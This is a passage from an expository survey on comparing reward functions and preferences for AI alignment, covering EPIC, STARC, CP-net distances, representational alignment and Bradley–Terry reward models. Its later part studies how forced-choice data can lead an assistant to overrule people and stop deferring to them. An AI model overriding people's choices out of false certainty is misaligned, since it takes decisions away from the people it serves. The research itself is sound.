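16*K* × ‖*R*_A‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

‖*R*_A‖ is the overall size of the true reward's values, and *K* is larger when the chosen transitions poorly match those the best policies make. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the regret, even in untested environments. But unless the distance is tiny, the bound may be too loose to help. In a world with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, weighting all transitions equally guarantees only that *K* is at most 4,096, so the multiplier 16*K*/(1 − γ) could be as high as 1.3 million.

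Skalse and colleagues also object that this bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, when it should compare it with the gap between the best and worst policies. If the best policy earns only 1 more than the worst, a loss of 0.9 is 90% of the largest possible loss, however large the rewards are. They make a related complaint about DARD, for which Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound.

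Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Its standard form removes shaping and one further difference, the way a reward spreads over the possible results of a single action. A ticket that pays 10 half the time and a ticket that always pays 5 have the same expected reward, so replacing one with the other doesn't change which policy is better. One standard form that removes both is

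*c*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S′*) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S′*)],

where *S′* is a random result of taking action *a* in state *s*. *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would collect on average from *s*. The formula therefore gives how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy does in that state.

The next step divides the standard form by its size *n*, which removes differences of scale. (If the standard form is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.) The last step measures the distance *m* between the results:

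*d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = *m*(*c*(*R*₁)/*n*(*c*(*R*₁)), *c*(*R*₂)/*n*(*c*(*R*₂))).

STARC is a family because *n* and *m* can vary, though both can be the ordinary straight-line measure. Every member is a pseudometric, and the distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

Write *J*₁(π) for what a policy π earns on average under *R*₁, the true reward. Suppose that *R*₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, so that a system trained on *R*₂ might move from π₁ to π₂. For every such pair, Skalse and colleagues prove that

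*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂).

The constant *U* depends on the environment and on the version of the distance, but not on the reward functions. A lower bound has also been proved. For any two reward functions, some move of this kind causes a loss of at least *L* times the product of the same range and distance, where *L* is another positive constant. So the worst possible loss is a small share of that range if and only if the distance is small enough.

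EPIC has no such lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance could have one in arbitrary environments. If every action leads to a random state, and rewards depend only on the states, then all policies earn the same reward and optimizing a mistaken one does no harm. STARC avoids this problem by taking the environment into account, so in that environment the distance between any two such rewards is zero.

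### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 candidate distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds. For each pair, they calculated the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward. EPIC's correlation with this regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. The STARC distance built most like them had a correlation of 0.856, which still leaves more than a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. The choice of *n* and *m* also mattered. Adding up absolute differences instead of using straight-line distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Keeping EPIC's standard form but basing both *n* and *m* on the largest single value lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

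These distances can be calculated exactly only in small environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate them from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0 and the reversed reward at distance 2, but the estimates were 0.90 and 1.71. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.38 for a random reward. The order is correct, which Skalse and colleagues say is enough for ranking reward functions. Bontempi wants more than this, because nobody could tell from an estimate of 0.90 alone that the two rewards were equivalent.

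Later work has concentrated on missing data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them. In a small simulation, EPIC's standard form for one transition should have been the same every time, but its standard deviation was 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with about three-quarters missing.

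Nyanhongo and colleagues' distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four more averages to the standard form and relies mostly on transitions that are likely to be in the data. If few of the transitions that the environment naturally produces are missing from the data, SRRD's bound on the remaining shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. They then used the distances to guess which agent a reward function belonged to, in 28 combinations of task and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. With the game scores of StarCraft II, for instance, SRRD was right 76.5 per cent of the time and EPIC 67.4 per cent.

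Recognising an agent is a different task from predicting regret, so these results don't show that SRRD is the better guide to safety. They also don't show how it compares with STARC, because the classification test compared SRRD only with EPIC, DARD and a plain correlation. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because calculating *V* can take about as much computing as training a policy, and avoiding that computation was the main reason for comparing rewards directly.

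### Two machines at the same distance

Suppose two machines choose lunch for the person whose reward is (0, 1, 2) for soup, salad and curry. Machine A has the reward (1, 0, 2), and Machine B has (0, 2, 1). Since there is only one choice, there is no shaping to remove, so the standard form is each reward minus its average. That gives (−1, 0, 1) for the person, (0, −1, 1) for Machine A and (−1, 1, 0) for Machine B. Both machines' rewards have a correlation of 1/2 with the person's, so both are at a Pearson distance of 0.5 from it.

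The two machines' reward functions are equally distant from the person's, yet Machine A serves curry, the person's favourite, and Machine B serves salad. The person loses half the difference in value between their favourite and least favourite meals by getting salad instead of curry. The distances are equal because they take account of every choice a machine might face, and each machine ranks one pair of meals wrongly. If the curry runs out, Machine A serves soup, the meal the person likes least, while Machine B correctly serves salad.

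They also have the same worst-case regret. Machine A is indifferent between soup, which the person values at 0, and a coin toss between salad and curry, which the person values at 1.5. Machine B is indifferent between curry, which the person values at 2, and a coin toss between soup and salad, which the person values at 0.5. With either machine, the most the person could lose is therefore 1.5 out of a possible 2. The tie is correct as a measure of the worst case, but someone who always has curry available has good reason to prefer Machine A.

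The tie also depends on weighting the three meals equally. A user of EPIC has to choose such weights, and the table shows what happens when one meal counts for less.

| Weights on soup, salad and curry | Distance to Machine A | Distance to Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.73 | 0.37 |

This affects a claim that Skalse and colleagues make about STARC. They prove that any pseudometric that gives an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret is *bilipschitz equivalent* to the STARC distances, meaning that one distance always lies between two fixed positive multiples of the other. They conclude that they have found "what is essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions.

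All three distances in the table satisfy the one-step version of STARC's definition, so they are equivalent in this sense, but they differ on which machine is nearer to the person. Equivalent distances are zero for the same pairs of rewards, and if a series of machines gets arbitrarily close to the target under one distance, it does so under the others. They can still rank two imperfect machines differently, and a buyer or regulator often wants to know which of the two is better.

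The distance depends on the environment as much as on the weights. In a kitchen with only soup and curry, Machine A ranks the meals as the person does and is at distance 0, but in one with only soup and salad, it ranks them in reverse and is at distance 1. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation, because engineers can calculate the distance for the environment where the system will operate. That is reasonable if the engineers know the environment in advance. Otherwise, EPIC has an advantage because it also scores transitions that are impossible in training but might become possible later, although a learned reward function is least reliable on those transitions.

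### Small errors and large losses

A reward function can be very close to the human one on average and still lead to disaster. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who ensure that a machine's values differ from human values in only a small share of possible states, and then let the machine optimise without limit. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong score can be enough to cause the worst possible outcome.

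Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate the four switch settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. A machine that rates the first three as people do but rates the last one 1 will favour the setting that causes the crash.

The share of states on which two such functions disagree is a metric, but a small share doesn't guarantee a small loss. The Pearson distance does better at the junction. It is 0.75 there, more than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards, but only because there are so few settings. Suppose people score 1,000 options at even intervals from 0 to 1, and a machine gives the same scores to all of them except the worst, which it scores 1.1. The machine then picks the worst option, although the Pearson distance is only 0.06. With a million options, the distance falls to 0.002 and the machine still picks the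 worst one.

STARC's upper bound is consistent with this, because *U* is fixed only for a given environment. For the bound to allow for a total loss, *U* has to be at least about 17 with 1,000 options and more than 500 with a million. So an engineer who doesn't know *U* can't tell whether a distance of 0.06 is safe.

A distance based on the largest single disagreement would detect the wrong score no matter how many options there were. In this example, it puts the human and the machine as far apart as possible. But a measure of this type did very badly with EPIC's standard form in the experiments on ordinary regret. Choosing between such measures partly means deciding how much a rare disaster matters compared with frequent small losses.

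In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues prove that for any allowed error and any allowed share of states above zero, some catastrophic machine passes the test. Its values match human values almost everywhere, except for a thin spike at the state people consider worst. STARC's theorems assume a finite number of states, so they do not rule out such a machine. A further result concerns machines that value everything people value but weigh it differently. A restaurant's machine might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as the owner does, and still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

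Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such machines exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also admit that the spike isn't a natural way for a machine to go wrong. Their results therefore show that a small average error doesn't guarantee safety when a system optimises hard, but not that small errors usually end in disaster.

### When the human side is uncertain or divided

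All these calculations treat the human reward as a known list of numbers. Researchers have such a list in benchmarks, often because they wrote it themselves. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. One substitute is an approximation learned from a large amount of human data. If the approximation is within 0.05 of the true reward, then by the triangle inequality a machine's reward is at most 0.05 farther from the true reward than from the approximation.

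However, somebody has to establish the figure of 0.05 without knowing the true reward. Skalse and Abate warn that if a slight error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large one in the inferred reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods and placing more trust in the largest cluster. This helps if the methods make independent mistakes, but methods that all learn from the same flawed data may agree on the wrong reward function.

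There may also be no single true reward. Suppose a person likes soup least but can't rank salad against curry. We can represent this with two reward functions, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Machine C has the reward (0, 1, 2) and serves curry. Machine D has the reward (0, 1, 1), which rates salad and curry equally. The table gives the Pearson distances between the machines' rewards and the person's two reward functions, with equal weights on the meals.

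| Way of measuring | Machine C | Machine D |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest reward | 0 | 0.26 |
| Distance to the farthest reward | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average of the two distances | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Distance to the average reward | 0.26 | 0 |

Machine C is closer by the first and third measures and Machine D by the other two. We can't work out mathematically which measure to use, because that depends on why there are two reward functions. If the person has one true reward and we don't know which it is, using the nearest-reward measure is reckless, since Machine C may have matched the wrong one. If both rankings are permissible, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, Machine C does nothing wrong by serving curry, but the farthest-reward measure penalises it for doing so. If the two rewards belong to two people who eat together, the nearest-reward measure allows Machine C to please one of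 them at every meal and ignore the other.

Averaging the rewards turns two unranked meals into equally good ones, so any small improvement to the curry would make Machine D choose it. The average also requires a common unit, as it did for Ana and Ben. For example, if we wrote the second reward as (0, 20, 10), the average would favour salad.

Requiring a metric rules out the nearest-reward measure. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) are both at distance 0 from the person but 0.5 from each other, which violates the triangle inequality. The farthest-reward measure extends to a proper distance between sets, called the Hausdorff distance. By that distance, a machine matches the person perfectly only if it too has both rewards and leaves salad and curry unranked. Machine C therefore does not match perfectly, even if the person's preferences permit every lunch it serves.

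## Comparing incomplete rankings and patterns of similarity

A person who likes soup least and can't rank salad against curry has two definite preferences, salad over soup and curry over soup. She has no single reward function to compare with a machine's, but anyone can check whether the machine shares those two preferences. Checking many pairs of options this way produces a distance between two sets of preferences without assigning a number to any option.

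### Counting disagreements

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Suppose a traveller ranks coach, train and plane from best to worst, and a booking system ranks train, plane and coach. The rankings put coach and train in opposite orders, and also coach and plane, but both put train above plane, so the distance is 2. With three options, the largest possible distance is 3, which occurs when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

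This is a metric for complete rankings without ties. Rankings of the same options therefore form a common space of the kind Bontempi asks for, even if the values behind them share no unit. But the metric weights every disagreement equally, so a disagreement about a window seat counts as much as one about someone's life.

People seldom rank every option. When options have several features, people often state preferences about one feature at a time. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) is a set of such statements, for example that a diner prefers red wine to white with meat. Each statement holds other things equal, so this one compares only meals that contain meat and are identical except for the wine.

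Suppose the owner of a delivery van prefers fast routes to slow ones, and routes around a school to routes past it. A fast route around the school is then best, and a slow one past it is worst. These preferences don't determine how a fast route past the school ranks against a slow one around it, because each is better in one respect and she hasn't said how to weigh speed against avoiding the school.

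*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) extends the Kendall tau distance to incomplete rankings like hers. A pair of options adds 0 if both sides rank it the same way or neither side ranks it, and 1 if they rank it in opposite ways. If only one side ranks it, the pair adds a penalty *p*, which must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. The total is divided by the number of pairs that at least one side ranks, to get a figure between 0 and 1.

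One purpose of this distance is to compare a person's preferences with ethical priorities, which a second CP-net can express. Suppose the ethical priorities for the van favour slow routes over fast ones and, like the owner's preferences, favour routes around the school. The two rankings order two of the six pairs of routes the same way and two in opposite ways. Each also leaves unranked one pair that the other ranks. If *p* is 0.5, the differences total 3 and the distance is 3/6, or 0.5.

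Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, explain how a system could use this distance. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it goes down the person's ranking until it finds a decision close enough to the ethical priorities, as defined by a second threshold.

The exact distance takes a long time to calculate because every yes-or-no feature doubles the number of options. Nine features produce 512 options and 130,816 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compare two CP-nets of that size, so they devised two approximations that take about 27 milliseconds. They tested whether each approximation correctly identified which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, using 1,000 randomly generated CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine, with *p* set at 0.5. One was wrong in about 9 per cent of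 cases and the other in about 13 per cent. They had no suitable real-world data, so the results don't show how well either approximation works on real people's preferences.

The more accurate approximation also fills in every gap in an incomplete ranking. It takes the features in a fixed order and uses the later ones only to break ties. If speed comes first, it ranks every fast route above every slow one for the van's owner, a priority she never expressed. The distance from her preferences to the ethical priorities is then 2/3. If the school comes first, the distance is 1/3. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore override her preferences in the first case and follow them in the second.

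As with reward functions, two sets of preferences can be a small distance apart and still differ on a rare but serious exception. Suppose two CP-nets with nine features differ in one statement about the last feature in the order, and that statement applies only when the other eight features take particular values. By the same approximation, the distance between them is 1/130,816. The statement might forbid the one combination that would kill somebody, and any practical threshold would still let the system follow preferences that violate it. The second threshold wouldn't help, because the system uses it only after the first test has failed.

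In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that estimated the distance faster and more accurately than existing approximations. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) applied CP-nets to ethics by modelling people's judgements about breaking rules.

### Why the penalty is at least one half

The lower limit on *p* follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose one person prefers *a* to *b*, another prefers *b* to *a*, and a third doesn't rank them. The first two are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance *p* from the third. Going from the first to the second through the third covers 2*p*, which can't be shorter than the direct distance of 1, so *p* must be at least 1/2.

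A penalty of one half or more is also sufficient, because the inequality then holds for any single pair of options, whichever of these three positions people take, and adding up over all pairs preserves it. If the penalty *p* were 0, someone with no preferences at all would be at distance 0 from everyone.

Giving up the triangle inequality loses something, but perhaps not much. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) studied measures that satisfy a relaxed version of it, in which the direct distance between two lists can be up to a fixed multiple of the distance through other lists. With a penalty of 0.25, that multiple is 2. They showed that such a measure always lies between two fixed positive multiples of some metric.

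Researchers who want a metric must still choose a value for the penalty. *Bayesian inference of a new Mallows model for characterising symptom sequences* (2023), a study of the order in which a disease's symptoms appear, calls 0.5 a "neutral penalty score". *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), an unpublished draft, uses 1, so that a pair tied in only one ranking counts as much as a pair whose order is reversed. Both deal with ties, the case for which Fagin and colleagues introduced the penalty.

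There is a reasonable argument for 0.5. At that value, the total is half the number of preferences one side has and the other lacks. A reversal counts twice as much as a gap because in a reversal each side has a preference the other lacks. But 0.5 is neutral only if a missing preference and an extra one are equally bad.

### Filling a gap or reversing a preference

Suppose a patient prefers an operation now (*a*) to the same operation in a year (*b*), but can't rank either against treatment with drugs (*c*). Machine E ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. Machine F ranks *b* above *a* and, like the patient, doesn't rank either against *c*.

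Machine E agrees with the patient about *a* and *b* and fills two gaps, so its distance from the patient is 2*p*. Machine F reverses one preference and fills no gaps, so its distance is 1. The two machines are equally far from the patient at a penalty of 0.5, and Machine E is farther at any higher penalty. The triangle inequality rules out a lower penalty, so Machine E can never be nearer by the raw count.

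Yet Machine E recommends the operation now, and the patient prefers no other option to that. If only the two operations are available, Machine F makes the patient wait a year for no benefit. A patient who wants to hear about the drugs before deciding may still object more to Machine E, because it would dismiss the drugs. The patient's preferences don't determine how bad it is to fill a gap, so whoever chooses *p* decides this. As with the lunch preferences, a good choice of *p* would depend partly on why the options are unranked.

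Other ways of counting give different results. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) completes two incomplete rankings in every consistent way and compares the results. Its nearest-neighbour distance is the distance between the closest pair of completions, one from each ranking. Its Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any completion of either ranking to the nearest completion of the other.

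| Way of measuring | Machine E (fills two gaps) | Machine F (reverses one preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count, *p* = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw count, *p* = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.5, divided by pairs ranked on at least one side | 0.33 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.5, divided by number of options | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 |
| Hausdorff | 2 | 2 |

The third row uses the division in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, and the fourth uses the one in *CPMETRIC*, which the same four researchers wrote in the same year. Both divisions produce a figure that looks like a share of the possible disagreement, but only the first division makes Machine E three times as close to the patient as Machine F.

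Filling a gap in a ranking adds nothing to the nearest-neighbour distance, but this distance, like the distance to the nearest reward function, isn't a metric. The Hausdorff distance is a metric, and it again gives the two machines the same distance.

### Patterns of similarity

Counting disagreements requires each side to have at least some preferences. Another approach compares only how similarly each side represents different things. A language model might represent "steal a sweet" as a list of a thousand numbers, and nobody knows what the corresponding list in a person would be. But the person can judge how similar stealing a sweet is to picking up illegal items at the post office, and we can calculate how close the model's lists for those two actions are. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems' internal representations agree, and researchers often measure it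 by correlating the two systems' similarities across many pairs of items.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this kind of agreement helps a machine learn values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions and asked people to rate each one from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, such as honesty and fairness. People also judged how similar the actions were. The researchers obtained similarity tables for the same actions from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of GPT, all of which now belong to earlier generations.

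Each table guided a simple learning program, which repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the human rating. The program used the table to generalise, so a low score for one action also lowered the scores it predicted for similar ones. After 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 without feedback.

The more closely a model's table matched the human one, the better the program did on the unseen actions. Across models, alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average morality score and at −0.69 with the number of bad actions (those that people rated below 50). The same pattern held for eight of the other nine qualities. The exception was difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suggest varies too much with each person's abilities.

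The results were weaker while the program was still learning. The correlation between alignment and bad actions was slightly positive for morality (0.14), and also positive for compassion, integrity and loyalty. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that human-like representations make learning safer as well as faster. A control experiment supports that conclusion more clearly. When the program judged similarity by the length of the descriptions, it took about 594 bad actions in 1,000 choices while learning morality, compared with 38 when it used the human table.

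Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models choose actions directly. Most took almost no bad actions, so the task was too easy to show much about them. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all 50 actions concerned justice. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues later reported in *Nature* (2025) that vision models generalised better after training that brought their measures of similarity between images closer to human judgements. This result supports the general approach but not its use with values.

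Correlating two tables requires knowing which item in one corresponds to which item in the other. The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which the mathematician Facundo Mémoli developed, doesn't need this information. It looks for the matching between two collections that best preserves the distances within each. If *d*(*i*, *k*) is a distance in the first collection, *d′*(*j*, *l*) a distance in the second, and π(*i*, *j*) the share of the total weight that matches item *i* with item *j*, the cost of a matching is

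Σ (*d*(*i*, *k*) − *d′*(*j*, *l*))² π(*i*, *j*) π(*k*, *l*),

where the sum covers all combinations of items. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest possible cost (some definitions also halve it). It is zero when some matching preserves both the weights and every distance, so it is a pseudometric on collections. Genji Kawakita and colleagues used this method in 2024 to match people's judgements of how similar colours are with those of GPT-4, without telling the algorithm which colour was which.

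### Whether similarity is a distance

The original Gromov–Wasserstein distance assumes that the distances within each collection obey the rules of a metric. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's judgements of similarity break these rules. His participants overwhelmingly preferred the statement that North Korea is similar to China to the statement that China is similar to North Korea, so their judgements weren't symmetric. He argued against the triangle inequality with the example that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar at all. He also noted that people recognise some things as identical to themselves more reliably than others, although a metric puts everything at distance zero from itself.

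Tversky proposed instead that similarity depends on features. Two things are more similar the more features they share and the fewer each has that the other lacks. If the features of the thing we start from count for more, a little-known country will seem more similar to a famous one than the famous one does to it.

The Cuba example is the easiest to answer, because it compares one pair of countries by location and another by politics. If we compare all three countries by location alone, Cuba is no longer close to Russia and the violation disappears. Chang's point that a comparison needs a covering value applies here too. Similarity ratings also have no natural zero, so we can always restore the triangle inequality by adding a large enough constant to every distance between different things. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8,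 which satisfy it. Tversky recognised that the order of people's similarity judgements can't by itself refute the inequality.

The asymmetry is harder to reconcile with a metric, but two psychologists proposed ways to do so. Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that perceived similarity depends on distance and on how crowded the space is around each item. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from biases towards particular items, such as better-known ones, rather than from similarity itself. Either account can preserve the metric, but only with extra assumptions about each item. Researchers will miss the asymmetry if they treat raw ratings as distances, or if they assume that the table is symmetric and use only half of it, as Wynn and colleagues did.

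We can still define a metric between a person and a machine. If both fill in a table of similarity ratings for the same items, we can take the straight-line distance between the tables, even if neither table obeys the rules of a metric. Tversky's evidence counts against placing the items themselves in a metric space, not against measuring the distance between the tables.

### Matching patterns and opposite preferences

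Similarity alone doesn't show which option is better. Suppose a person values soup at 0, salad at 1 and curry at 3, and we measure how similar two meals are by the gap between their values. Machine G values soup at 3, salad at 2 and curry at 0. For both, the gap is 1 between soup and salad, 2 between salad and curry, and 3 between soup and curry. The patterns of similarity are identical, but the machine ranks the meals in the reverse order.

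Wynn and colleagues' learning program didn't have this problem, because it learned which actions were good from human ratings and used the similarity table only to apply those ratings to other actions. But the table can also be misleading, since actions that are similar in subject can differ in value. The GPT models were asked how "related" two descriptions were, and returning a lost wallet is closely related to keeping it. A program that relied on such a table might learn that returning the wallet is good and predict that keeping it is good too.

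In the lunch example, one reported preference is enough to determine which way the ranking runs. If the person prefers curry to soup, we can reject Machine G, and the only remaining values that match all three gaps rank the meals as the person does. This works because we know which meal is which. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance doesn't use that information, so a machine that values soup at 0, salad at 3 and curry at 1 is also at distance zero from the person. That machine prefers curry to soup too, but it serves salad because it values salad most.

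## What forced choices do to preference data

One reported preference was enough to rule out Machine G. Developers of language models collect many such reports because they have no list of everything people value. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developer trains a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict these picks. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, the person usually faces a *forced choice*, meaning they must pick one answer and cannot say "neither".

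### From picks to rewards

Reward models commonly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person picks *x* is

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))),

where exp(*z*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent. If *x* has the higher reward by 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if by 2, it is 88 per cent. The formula also works in reverse. If *p* is the share of times that people pick *x*, then

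*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A share of 95 per cent therefore means a difference in reward of about 2.94. Training adjusts the rewards to make the actual picks as probable as possible.

Differences in reward measure how consistently people pick one answer, which isn't always how much better they think it is. If someone always buys the cheaper of two otherwise identical tickets, even to save a cent, no finite difference in reward is large enough to match that consistency.

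In the formula, an even split also can only mean that the two rewards are equal. Suppose a patient asks about a diagnosis. Answer A is frank, answer B is gentler but leaves some things out, and A+ is the same as A except that it explains a confusing term. An annotator can't rank frankness against gentleness. She picks A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, but splits evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B.

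No rewards fit these picks. The even splits require all three answers to have the same reward, while the first comparison requires a gap of 2.94. This is the small-improvement argument again, in the form of data. Training settles for a compromise, in which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the annotator sees each pair equally often, B ends up halfway between the other two. Let *d* be the gap between B and each of them. A+ wins 0.95 of its comparisons with A and 0.5 of those with B, so

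1 / (1 + exp(−2*d*)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) = 1.45,

which gives *d* ≈ 0.66. The table shows what the reward model then predicts, and how the predictions change if the developer asks some questions more often than others.

| Comparison | Annotator's picks | Prediction, equal numbers of questions | Prediction, ten times as many on A+ and A | Prediction, ten times as many on each pair with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
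| A+ over A | 95% | 79% | 92% | 57% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% | 78% | 54% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% | 78% | 54% |

With equal numbers of questions about each pair, the reward model understates the annotator's one preference and adds two false ones. Asking more questions in the same proportions doesn't help, because the best fit stays the same. Changing the proportions changes the strength of the false preferences, even though the annotator hasn't changed. If training simply maximises the reward, even a small false preference matters, because the language model will always write A+ and never B.

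If the annotator had thought A and B equally good, she would also have picked A+ over B about 95 per cent of the time, and the formula would have fitted perfectly. A bad fit is therefore some evidence that she can't rank the answers, but a developer can detect it only by asking about all three pairs many times. A divided group of annotators could also produce a bad fit. If half firmly prefer frank answers and half firmly prefer gentle ones, their pooled picks could match the table exactly, even though each annotator has a complete ranking.

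### A rational person who seems to make mistakes

People forced to choose between unranked options don't necessarily choose at random. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, adds them up with weights that vary from one choice to the next. They prove that a learner will model this person as someone with a single utility function who makes mistakes.

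The utilities given earlier for Sartre's student show how this works. Staying scored 10 and 4, joining 4 and 9, and joining with the training 5 and 10. Suppose his weight on the first column averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that he picks one option over another is then approximately

Φ(*D* / (0.1 × *G*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. *D* is the difference between the options' average scores, and *G* is the gap between their differences in the two columns. Staying averages 7 and joining 6.5, so *D* is 0.5. Staying is ahead by 6 in one column and behind by 5 in the other, so *G* is 11. He therefore picks staying about 68 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, he picks joining with the training over staying 68 per cent of the time. He never picks joining without the training over joining with it, because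 both columns favour the training.

The learner models him as valuing the three options at 7, 6.5 and 7.5 and sometimes choosing wrongly. When he picks joining over staying, the learner treats that choice as an error, although he ranks neither option above the other.

The proof assumes that the student has exactly two utilities, combines them by a weighted sum, and draws a new weight each time from a distribution concentrated around an intended value. The last assumption is strong. A student who intends to give his mother and the war equal weight almost has a ranking that he applies unsteadily, but Sartre's student had no such intention. Benavoli and colleagues reply that other ways of resolving a forced choice have the same effect.

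Suppose the annotator settles hard cases without any randomness, by always picking the shorter answer, and that A is the shortest and A+ the longest. She picks A+ over A because it is better, A over B because it is shorter, and B over A+ because it is shorter. Each answer wins once and loses once, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three the same reward, which doesn't reflect her real preference for A+ over A.

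Benavoli and colleagues care about the appearance of error because it affects whether a machine will defer to people. In their model, an assistant can carry out a proposal, drop it, or let the person decide. If the person never makes mistakes, the assistant never does worse by letting them decide. If the person sometimes errs and the assistant is certain of what they want, the assistant always expects to do better by deciding alone. Because forced choices can make people appear to err, they can teach an assistant to overrule someone who has made no mistake.

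This conclusion holds only if the assistant is certain. Each of 1,000 simulations used 30 noisy preferences from a person with one utility function. An assistant that made only a single best guess about that function never deferred, but assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The proof also gives a second remedy, which is to let people report that two options are unranked. If a rational person can do this, no other action is better than deferring.

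### Equal, unranked or uncertain

Wang argues that the difficulty goes beyond training data. Current AI agents choose by optimising, and Wang's *Identification Problem* is that optimisers can't tell unranked options from equally good ones. A weighted sum can't make this distinction because it never leaves two options unranked.

Some designers avoid weights by computing a Pareto set, which contains every option that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. In a study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sharing over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance but keeps organs in transit longer. The researchers identified the rules that were worse than some alternative and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

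This is useful, but a Pareto set doesn't show how its members compare. Three apples and four oranges can be in the same set as one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper finds the bundles equally good or can't rank them. A set can even contain two options when everyone agrees which is better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so both stay in the set.

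Another possible sign of a hard choice is the *entropy* of a policy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. An agent that picks Lisbon over Barcelona half the time has the highest possible entropy for two options, and one that picks Lisbon 10 per cent of the time has less than half as much. But Wang argues that high entropy can just as well indicate that the cities are equally good or that the agent is uncertain.

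Wang claims that choices alone can't clearly show whether two options are equally good, unranked, or ones the chooser is uncertain about. That is true when people choose between a single pair of options, but slightly improving one option can reveal more. If travellers split evenly between Lisbon and another city because the two are equally good, a noticeable hotel discount in Lisbon should end the split. It need not do so if the cities are unranked, and travellers who have no idea which city they would enjoy may also ignore the discount. Wang is therefore right that choices can't clearly identify uncertainty, but the claim is too strong about equality, which a small improvement can help rule out.

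One of three consequences for alignment that Wang describes is the *blockage problem*, which arises when people hold that no exact weighting of their values is correct. Even if all experts in ethics agreed with certainty that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness are permissible, an agent that needs one exact weighting couldn't represent their view. The agent might still choose options that they permit, so the misrepresentation need not lead to bad conduct.

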